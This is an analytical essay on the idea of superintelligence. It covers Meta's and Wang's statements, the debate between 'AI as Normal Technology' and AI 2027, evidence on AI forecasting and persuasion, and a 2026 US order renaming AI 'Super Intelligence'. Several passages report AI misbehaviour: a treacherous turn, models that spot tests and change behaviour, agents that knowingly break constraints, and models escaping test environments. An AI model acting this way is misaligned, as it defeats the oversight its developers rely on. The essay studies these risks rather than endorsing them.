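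Self-improvement poses an even bigger problem for Meta's argument. Zuckerberg writes that a self-improving AI might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of power. With that advantage, 1% of the world's computing would do slightly more work than the other 99%. He proposes that companies devote a large majority of their computing to people's own goals and only as much to self-improvement as they need to stay competitive. But if a company gave 10% of its computing to self-improvement and the resulting AI kept a 100-fold gain to itself, that AI would have about 11 times as much effective computing as the company's customers. His proposal would protect people only if the gains were much smaller or quickly reached everyone.

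Zuckerberg also argues that if billions of people come to trust their agents, developers must have solved alignment. Wide use would show that the agents are helpful and haven't yet done obvious harm, but it wouldn't rule out Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates until people can no longer stop it. An agent that faithfully serves its user could also be unsafe for other people.

The case for central safeguards has a different weakness, because someone has to run them. OpenAI's founders wanted strong public oversight of the most powerful systems but admitted that they didn't know how to design it. Zuckerberg fears laboratories that keep their best models secret, and *AI-Enabled Coups* gives a similar warning about exclusive access, but his remedy leaves much of the control with Meta. He promises users a private mode that even Meta can't see into. However, Axios' *Zuckerberg*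 (2026) noted that at the time of his essay, Meta's policies let it train on nearly every interaction people had with its AI service, except those in a recently added incognito mode.

Governments could combine the two approaches by letting everyone use models that are well understood and requiring outside approval for the few that might be able to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's 2023 threshold was meant to do roughly this. The drawback of combining them is that individuals would always be behind whoever held the strongest models, which is the imbalance Zuckerberg wants to avoid.

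### Wang's warning against a "handover"

Three months after Zuckerberg's essay, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded much less confident. Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, published "Superintelligence is Arriving" on X on November 22, 2026, according to *« La superintelligence arrive »* (Sola, 2026). He was responding to an Anthropic mathematician who had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. Other mathematicians had not yet read the proof. Wang wrote that models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all AI research, and that the remaining obstacles were specialised know-how, "plumbing" and experiments.

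Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reports that Wang doubted people could keep control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or of an AI 1,000 times smarter than people in every field. This is a far stronger sense of "superintelligence" than the one in Meta's product plans. Wang also said that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and called it "lazy thinking" for the industry to treat ASI as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe. In 2023, OpenAI's founders had come close to the view he criticised, writing that stopping superintelligence would be so difficult that "we have to get it right".

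When readers reacted with alarm, Wang replied that this path was not inevitable. He pointed out that Meta had delayed the launch of its Muse model for months, and that Zuckerberg had asked all companies to use most of their computing to serve customers. Zuckerberg also wants limits on self-improvement, so Wang's warning doesn't strictly contradict his essay. But Zuckerberg admits in the essay that a company that holds back will fall behind. Meta's limit allows whatever the company needs to stay competitive, so Meta would have to loosen the limit if a rival sped up.

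### Whether the word is marketing

*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Wang, writing from inside the industry, similarly criticized the claim that it is inevitable.

There is good evidence that the word serves companies' interests. Tom's Guide's *Mark Zuckerberg says AI superintelligence is 'now in sight'* noted that Meta's 2025 letter appeared shortly before an earnings call. Platformer linked the 2026 essay's proposals to Meta's business. Building data centres faster could help its new cloud business, chip controls hold back its Chinese rivals, and looser rules on training data would help it against lawsuits from artists and writers. PPC Land counted 55 uses of "superintelligence" in the essay and found no mention of advertising,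 which brings in nearly all of Meta's revenue. At OpenAI, Altman announced the turn towards superintelligence in January 2025 and two weeks later had to calm rumours that the company had already achieved AGI, according to *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025).

Companies could profit from what they write about superintelligence and still believe it, so what they give up for that belief is a better test of their sincerity. Meta's capital spending is a sacrifice, but it mostly shows confidence that AI will make money. The data centres could pay for themselves through heavy use of ordinary AI by billions of people, even if superintelligence never arrived.

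Delaying a release is better evidence that a company takes the danger seriously. Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" in his essay, so by Meta's own reckoning it gave up a lot by delaying Muse for several months. However, Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report that Meta had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it may have had little lead to lose. Outsiders also can't tell how much of the delay was for safety and how much was to improve the product.

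The Superalignment team at OpenAI is the clearest case in which work based on a belief about superintelligence competed with other uses of a company's chips, and by most accounts the team lost. Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Brockman answered that they wanted to rely more on rigorous testing of the models they were building. That change of method is defensible, but it doesn't explain why the team never received the computing it had been promised.

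Individual researchers have given up more. Departing OpenAI employees stood to lose their shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though Altman said it had never taken anyone's shares and promised to change the terms. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Someone who quits in protest gains little from hype, so this is fairly strong evidence that many researchers are sincere, but weaker evidence about how their employers make decisions.

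The criticism that "superintelligence" is a marketing term applies best to Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence" and Suleyman's "humanist superintelligence". Their product plans would read much the same if Zuckerberg had written "a very good personal assistant" and Suleyman "a program that diagnoses better than doctors". OpenAI's 2023 request for international inspections would make no sense with either phrase, because it is based on the possibility of AI that could overpower the people who built it.

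## AI as Normal Technology and the case against the concept

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, call the concept of superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity or the internet did, over decades, with people in control throughout. They therefore want governments to make society better at absorbing harm rather than restrict who can build advanced AI.

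Narayanan and Kapoor don't use "normal" to mean minor, and the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) treats their view as separate from the belief that AI is mostly hype. Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed some people, and Narayanan and Kapoor replied on their website, AI as Normal Technology, that these readers might have misunderstood it. Their argument doesn't assume that AI models will stop improving. It leaves out military AI, on which much of the case for racing and deterrence depends.

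### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody can rank different species, let alone machines, on a single scale of intelligence. They also think the thing to measure is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. In that sense they are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology, and AI is one more tool that adds to their power.

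Narayanan and Kapoor divide the danger into two steps: growing capabilities may give AI systems power, and that power may lead to loss of control. They say that people who worry about superintelligence expect capable AI to gain power whatever anyone does, and so try to give it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit its power. Engineers already know how to give a program access only to what its task requires, monitor it, and cut it off automatically when it crosses a limit.

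These methods work well for power that people hand over, but an AI might also take power. To prevent that, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on trial and error. They argue that if a robot told to get paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off long before anyone trusted it with a factory. Trial and error would catch a clumsy AI more reliably than a deceptive one. Rendall and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. They also cite investigations from 2026 into AI agents that knowingly broke rules meant to constrain them.

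Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, because developers can examine a model's internals and better AI helps them detect deception. This answer is reasonable for models like today's, but for much more capable ones it depends on the further claim that AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI themselves.

### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three kinds of progress and argue that each has its own speed limit.

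| Kind of progress | What slows it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Methods: researchers make AI more capable | Chips, money and a tendency to crowd around popular ideas | Most researchers neglected neural networks for decades |
| Applications: companies build products that work reliably | The need to learn from real use, where mistakes are costly | The game-playing program AlphaZero trained itself in hours, but self-driving cars took over two decades |
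| Adoption: people and organisations change how they work | Habits, training, law and reorganisation | Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned them around it |

A sudden advance in AI methods need not cause a sudden change in the economy. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

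Evidence from software development supports this part of the argument. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads didn't rise as much as coding activity either. As a rough illustration, suppose coding is 36% of the work behind a release and nothing else gets faster. Coding 2.8 times as fast would then raise releases by 30%, and even instant coding would raise them by only about 56%. Most of the remaining work would be deciding what to build, testing it and reviewing it. The gap could narrow as AI agents take over those tasks too.

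*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project team behind *AI 2027*, rejects the arguments for both slow adoption and strict speed limits. Slow adoption is also less of an obstacle to a takeoff than to economic growth. A takeoff doesn't require hospitals or law firms to reorganise, only that AI companies use AI in their own research, which they are eager to do. For example, METR estimated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7, while software releases elsewhere rose slowly.

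Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, so that estimate doesn't contradict them. Stronger denials now look less plausible. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, wrote that every experiment designed to test self-improvement had levelled off after a cycle or two, and that every major advance in AI design since 2023 had come from human researchers. People still direct the research at Anthropic, so nobody has yet observed the self-sustaining loop that Good described. But the acceleration has begun, so sceptics now have to explain why it will stop.

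### Whether anyone can define superintelligence

James Fearon, who doubts that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, also doubts that the concept of superintelligence has much content. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he asks how anyone can "constructively define" something that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. He calls the phrase "vastly exceeds human capabilities" a placeholder and suggests asking what a superintelligence could not do. On Scott Aaronson's blog, the psychologist Steven Pinker made the related argument that it makes no sense to ask for the IQ of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and that nobody can usefully extrapolate from human IQ to something far beyond it.

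Rendall and colleagues answer Fearon that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Before modern medicine, viruses killed people who could hardly have conceived of them. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses superintelligence because it is hard to imagine, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is likely. People had plenty of evidence that something was killing them before they knew about viruses, whereas nobody has yet seen the effects of a superintelligence.

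A more direct answer is that people can define something by its results. Someone who can't guess a chess program's next move can still predict that it will win. Genewein and colleagues likewise require an AI to outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts, but don't describe how it would do so. Such definitions compare performance on tasks, so they don't need an IQ score for machines. Pinker's objection is stronger against Bostrom's takeoff formula, which requires a unit of intelligence that Bostrom never supplied.

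Fearon is right that a definition of this kind can't settle what a superintelligence could do in a particular case. Anyone who claims that such an AI could find every submarine, for example, has to argue from facts about sensors and seawater.

### What extra intelligence cannot buy

Fearon also argues that some limits apply to any mind. If a general tosses a coin in private to choose between two attacks, no AI can know the choice beforehand. An AI can't discover the best possible health-care system either, because people disagree about who should benefit. Writing in 2025, he also doubted that an AI could predict whether it would be raining in Beijing on May 5, 2026.

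Weather forecasting shows how such a limit works. The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small errors in measuring today's weather grow until the forecast is useless. Suppose the error doubles every two days. A forecast then stays useful for this many days:

useful days = 2 × log₂(E / e)

Here e is the error at the start and E is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful. If E is 32 times e, the forecast is useful for 10 days. A more intelligent forecaster could reduce e by making better use of satellite data, but halving it adds only two days, and cutting it to a thousandth adds about 20. To forecast eight months ahead, the starting error would have to be about 4 × 10³⁴ times smaller. (Even this is too generous. In the real atmosphere the smallest errors grow fastest, and meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day weather at around two weeks.)

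Missing data are a separate obstacle. If nobody has measured the air over part of an ocean, even a brilliant forecaster has to build sensors and put them there. Experiments also take time. Thinking faster doesn't shorten a trial that follows patients for five years, though better designers might pick a more promising drug or find an early sign that it works.

But intelligence can help even someone who can't predict the outcome. The organiser of an outdoor concert in Beijing can't know eight months ahead whether it will rain, but can reserve a hall as a backup. An AI could make backup plans too, so limits on prediction protect people less than they seem to. Those limits matter most when a complicated plan has to work the first time and nobody can rehearse it, as with a strike on another country's nuclear weapons.

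Because these limits apply to everyone, an AI's possible lead depends on how far people are from reaching them. If the best human forecasts are useful for 10 days and no forecast can be useful for more than 14, nobody can get more than four days ahead. People turned out to have much more room for improvement in mathematics, where a proof requires no measurements or experiments and a computer can check it. In 2026 AI helped to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that one of the company's models found the central algorithm for the paper's refutation with no human input.

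Less than a year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had joined the AI 2027 team in forecasting that AI in early 2029 would still be unable to "independently discover new science". If mathematics counts as science, these results have already proved that forecast wrong. They are less of a problem for the original essay, which allowed that AI would far surpass people in a few fields, as it does in chess. Mathematics is like chess in that an AI can practise it without waiting for the outside world, so sciences that depend on laboratories are a better test of the speed limits the essay describes.

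### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They chose these two fields because they thought people were already close to the limit of possible performance in them. In their comparison, the trained people could work in teams and use simple automated tools.

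Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has not clearly failed, but the human lead has become small. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the best human forecasters were still narrowly ahead, but AI was likely to catch up in about six months, and some top forecasters were no longer confident of winning. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* reports that AI beat humans at predicting the success of 30 crowdfunding projects, a different skill from predicting elections. To refute Narayanan and Kapoor, AI would have to pull well ahead of people who have tools of their own. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *AI-augmented predictions* that giving forecasters AI assistants, one such tool, improved their forecasts.

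The evidence on persuasion is better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who was trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some returned for a second experiment after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place.

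| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The shifts are relative to people who chatted about something unrelated.)

The AI's lead disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words at a time, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. The AI therefore seems to have won by supplying more information faster rather than through deeper insight into people. In Bostrom's terms, this advantage is closer to speed superintelligence than to quality superintelligence. Human slowness mattered in this case, although Narayanan and Kapoor had written that it is irrelevant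 in most fields.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still stands as they worded it. Changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice, so the first experiments didn't test whether AI could persuade people to act against their interests. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already noted that people often give to charity voluntarily. But the reasoning behind the prediction looks weaker, because even the best human debaters were well short of the limit of persuasion. Changes in opinion and donations can also decide elections without anyone acting against their own interests.

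None of the debaters could use AI during the conversations. If they could have, they would probably have done best by sending whatever the AI wrote. Narayanan and Kapoor say much the same about people who play chess with a computer's help. Their claim that AI won't be more capable than people using AI could then be true without being reassuring, because the people would add almost nothing.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

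Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation will fail, whether it relies on licences, export controls on chips or bans on releasing models openly. The knowledge needed to build AI is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become ever more intrusive. Nonproliferation would also leave many services dependent on a few models, so a flaw in one model would affect every service that uses it. They favour building resilience to attacks and accidents instead, whatever their source.

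Concentration could also let the developer of the best AI influence a political contest, even if both sides can use the model, by deciding which positions it will argue for. The persuasion researchers raise this risk in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*. Having more developers would reduce any one developer's influence.

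In May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker can use AI without first reorganising a company. The outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same tools. Programs that search software for security holes have outperformed people for years, and anyone could download them. After a painful period when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, these programs became mainly tools for defence.

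Narayanan and Kapoor note that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions can delay dangerous uses by a few months at most. They would use that time to protect hospitals, schools and power grids, and to screen orders for synthetic biological material. Jackson also recommends this kind of resilience, for superintelligence as well as AGI, so people can support the policy without being sceptical about either. The policy depends on a competent government, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that US efforts had been underwhelming when they wrote.

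Resilience works best where defenders can repair a weakness quickly. A company can send out a software update within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that open models and more competition help against monopoly and ordinary misuse but would make an uncontrollable superintelligence harder to contain.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that probabilities can't resolve this conflict, because estimates of AI risk have no past record to draw on and vary by orders of magnitude. It calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. The AI Futures Project objects to giving such risks low priority,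 and the asteroid example supports its objection. Nobody knew in advance what the measurements would show, so at 2% it would have been sensible to start planning how to deflect the asteroid. If research can settle a question, that is a good reason to fund the research and to prefer precautions that governments can later reverse.

### What both camps would do now

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out where Narayanan and Kapoor agree with AI 2027. Both sides think that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything that top humans can, faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if anyone builds and deploys it within the next decade, the results won't be normal at all. They disagree about whether a company could build strong AGI in a laboratory. Narayanan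 and Kapoor think it would have to learn from use in the real world, which would slow its development.

Both camps thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the best models were usually right but not consistently so, which fits that expectation.

They also agree that alignment remains unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. The first four policies below come from the joint article. The last is one of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor expect to help no matter how AI develops.

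| Policy | Why it helps if AI is normal | Why it helps if superintelligence is near |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reports, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers | They expose faulty products and misuse | They expose misaligned models and secret automated research |
| Technical expertise in government | Officials can regulate everyday uses sensibly | Officials have a chance of recognising a takeoff |
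| No AI control of nuclear weapons or government decisions | Unreliable systems can't cause disasters there | A misaligned system has fewer easy routes to power |
| Research on alignment and other methods of control | Products do what their users want | People have a better chance of staying in control |
| Stronger defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons | They stop human attackers | They may slow down an AI attacker |

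The camps still disagree about measures that would help if one of them is right and do harm if the other is, such as open release or a pause. Lifland and his co-authors now want an industry-wide pause, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions imposed before any harm has occurred need an unusually strong justification. But Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to be ready to change course, and they have said their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

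Both camps think a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and both want AI companies to tell the public quickly how capable their systems are becoming. Regular figures on how much AI speeds up AI research would help show which camp is right, perhaps early enough to act on. METR's report on Anthropic was a start, despite its redactions.

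## The 2026 US order to call all AI "Super Intelligence"

Narayanan and Kapoor would drop the concept of superintelligence, but the US government has kept the word and changed its meaning. *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, an executive order that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and "AI" with "SI". The new name covers all AI, from the strongest models to spam filters. Superintelligence in this sense has existed for decades, so it is meaningless to ask when it will arrive or whether the first country to build it could dominate the others.

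Trump had announced the change a week earlier, as Walker (2026) reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the phrase already had a narrower technical meaning.

### What the order requires

The law firm Wiley sets out the details in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Agencies must use the new term, "to the maximum extent permitted by law", in letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy documents and other material that isn't legislation. The rule applies only to new documents. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts, grants and presidential orders keep their wording until amended. For example, the White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still refers to AI throughout its opening section.

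The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever counts as "artificial intelligence" under a statute that took effect on January 1, 2021, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The statute covers any "machine-based system" that can pursue objectives set by people and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The order doesn't require a system to reach any particular level of intelligence. Trump's January 2025 order on AI, in the Federal Register (2025), used the same definition, so the new order changes the name of the technology but not the range of systems that federal policy covers.

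That range could still change. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term, which put his deadline at November 28. It is unclear whether he met it. No draft seems to have been public by December 6, when Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, still gave only the 2021 definition, but Kratsios could have submitted one without publishing it.

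### The case for the name

The order mainly argues that the name "artificial intelligence" no longer fits the technology. It states that today's leading systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and help people do things in science and medicine that used to be impossible. Trump made the same point on December 4, in remarks that Giella quotes: "It's not artificial, it's super." He added that it might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be a little careful.

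This argument has some merit. "Artificial" can suggest an inferior imitation, which poorly describes systems that have proved theorems no mathematician had managed to prove. The old name was also inaccurate for some of what it covered, since hardly anyone thinks a spam filter is intelligent. If "artificial intelligence" can loosely label a whole field, "Super Intelligence" could too, as long as everybody knew it was only a label. A grander name might also lead officials to take the technology more seriously.

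The historical part of the argument is weaker. The scientists who introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 hoped that machines could simulate every feature of intelligence, which is more than current models reliably do. A bigger problem is that the reasons concern "today's frontier systems", whereas the definition covers any program that makes a prediction for a purpose people have chosen. The argument might justify a new name for the strongest models, but not giving a spam filter the same name. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate even for advanced systems.

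The name also suits the administration's policy. Trump wants America to keep its lead in AI, which he expects to improve the lives of all Americans, and he has resisted calls for new safety rules. The order uses the term to praise machines that companies already sell, whereas most of the people who made "superintelligence" a political word used it to warn about machines that do not exist yet.

### The Accord on Super Intelligence

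On the day he signed the order, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from six companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build large models, are not on the list.

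The Accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, but it gives no dates. On December 3, the companies and the administration agreed on some dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| What each company promised | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Announce a plan by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
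| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | December 31, 2026 |
| An outside auditor who assesses the controls | Hire by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing the audit |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The controls should also keep models from breaking into computer systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the December statement, which raises the issue again.

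None of this creates a legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The text acknowledges that laws might follow. Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. The new dates make the promises easier to check, because by January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. But a company could meet every deadline in the table before an auditor had found anything, and the Accord sets no penalty for failing an audit.

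The Accord's title is also misleading, although its promises concern only frontier models, while the order applies "Super Intelligence" to all AI. Neither document limits the term to AI far beyond human ability. The six companies agreed to monitor and audit their most advanced models, whatever level those models reach, but someone who knew only the older meaning might think they had agreed how to control machines much smarter than people. Such audits could help if one of the companies built a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but the Accord contains no special rule for that case.

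Five days later, Trump set up the "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. National intelligence director Jay Clayton leads the task force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

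The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use technology, and the control and accountability of models, which is the area closest to Bostrom's concerns.

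### How states, Congress and agencies responded

The next day, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence", whatever new name federal agencies adopt. A company that reports to both the federal and California governments may need two names for the same product. Wiley warns that federal terms could also diverge from those in international standards and in companies' own compliance rules.

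Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted on December 1 that Congress would not adopt the new usage either. Starting the following year, he wrote, it would use "SI" only for a frontier language model that is close to "the high bar of super intelligence" or has reached it. This would roughly preserve the older meaning. Congress's wording matters because Trump has asked it to put the new term into law.

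Federal agencies have mostly complied, Giella found, though not consistently. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the supply chain for AI, calls it the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary standards for AI, has posted a notice that it is updating its communications. (At NIST, "SI" already stands for the international system of units.)

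White House staff were also slow to change. They were still saying "artificial intelligence" when Trump declared on October 8 that anyone who used the phrase was "THE ENEMY", according to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026). On November 29, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026) that he planned to make the new term mandatory in the United States. The September order gives him no basis for that because it binds only the executive branch.

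### One sentence with two meanings

The sentence "Superintelligence should be banned until it is safe", if it uses the word in Bostrom's sense, is about machines far beyond human ability. Almost certainly nobody has built one, so the ban would take no product off the market, though enforcing it might stop some ordinary research. "Safe" would mean, above all, that people could still correct the system or switch it off.

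Under the order's definition of "Super Intelligence", the same sentence would ban spam filters. A spam filter is a machine-based system that people gave the objective of keeping junk out of an inbox. It predicts how likely each message is to be junk and decides where to put it within a virtual environment, the inbox. Programs that recommend a driving route or flag a suspicious card payment qualify for similar reasons. All of them would be illegal until someone showed they were safe. It is unclear how anyone would show this for a spam filter, which will always misplace some messages.

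Other sentences change just as much:

| Sentence | In Bostrom's sense | In the order's sense |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence does not exist yet." | Almost certainly true | False |
| "America leads the world in superintelligence." | At most a claim about who is closest to building it | A claim about today's AI industry |
| "Children should learn to use superintelligence." | Advice about a technology that may never exist | A proposal for ordinary computer lessons |
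| "No one could control a superintelligence." | A serious and disputed prediction | Plainly false, since anyone can turn off a spam filter |

People can exploit the term's double meaning without lying. An opponent of a ban on superintelligence can make the ban sound absurd by pointing to everything the government now calls Super Intelligence. A company under pressure to make superintelligence safe can respond by describing the safeguards on its current chatbot.

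Spelling does little to prevent confusion between the order's term and the industry's. Giella notes that the industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word, while the order writes "Super Intelligence" as two capitalized words. The two sound the same in speech, and writers are already mixing them. Both Giella and Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for a privacy professionals' association, use the one-word form when they describe what the order requires.

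### Where the confusion could matter

The order does not change any statutes, since only Congress can amend them. A president can choose the words agencies use in their own letters, but a court deciding whether a law covers a particular program will start from the definition Congress passed. Changing a regulation also requires a separate procedure.

Kratsios's draft could therefore have more effect than the order, if Congress adopted it. If he reuses the 2021 definition, SI and AI would become synonyms in law. If he limits SI to the most capable models and Congress substitutes it for AI in existing statutes, those statutes would cover less than they do now. Wiley expects any changes to affect the laws behind NIST's work on standards and federal AI research. Under the narrower definition, NIST might lose its mandate to write guidance for simpler programs, such as those that sort job applications,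 even though these can do harm without being very capable.

The risk for a bill depends on whether it defines "superintelligence". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported on one such bill six days before Trump signed his order. The Sanders-Casar bill has its own definitions, so a court would have no reason to use the order's definition, though voters who hear only the bill's title might. A later bill that left the word undefined would be more open to dispute, especially if federal law had a general definition by then.

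Contracts are a more immediate problem, because Wiley expects agencies to use the new term in requests for bids. If an agency asks whether a product contains Super Intelligence, a company that sells fraud-detection software should answer yes under the order's definition, but its engineers would say no. The agency would solve this by citing the 2021 statute in its question. Contracts signed before the order still say "AI", so the company could have to describe the same product in two ways.

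Poll results could shift without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 60% of people who understand "superintelligence" in the older sense want to ban it, compared with 15% of those who think it means any AI. If one respondent in ten thinks it means any AI, a poll would show 55.5% support for a ban. If half of them do, it would show 37.5%. Pollsters can avoid this by describing the technology before they ask about it, as the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey did. When questions don't define the term, answers from before and after September 2026 may not be comparable.

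Treaties normally define their terms, so misunderstandings are more likely in the speeches and talks that come before them. According to Wiley's summary of his September 23 speech to the UN Security Council, Kratsios praised the opportunities that SI offers and opposed new international bodies that could hold back innovation. He was talking about AI in general, but a foreign official who knew only the older meaning could conclude that the United States had considered international controls on machines far smarter than people and rejected them. His objection would apply to those machines too, but a government that opposes a new regulator for today's products might still accept limits on much more dangerous machines, and its negotiators would need a separate word for them.
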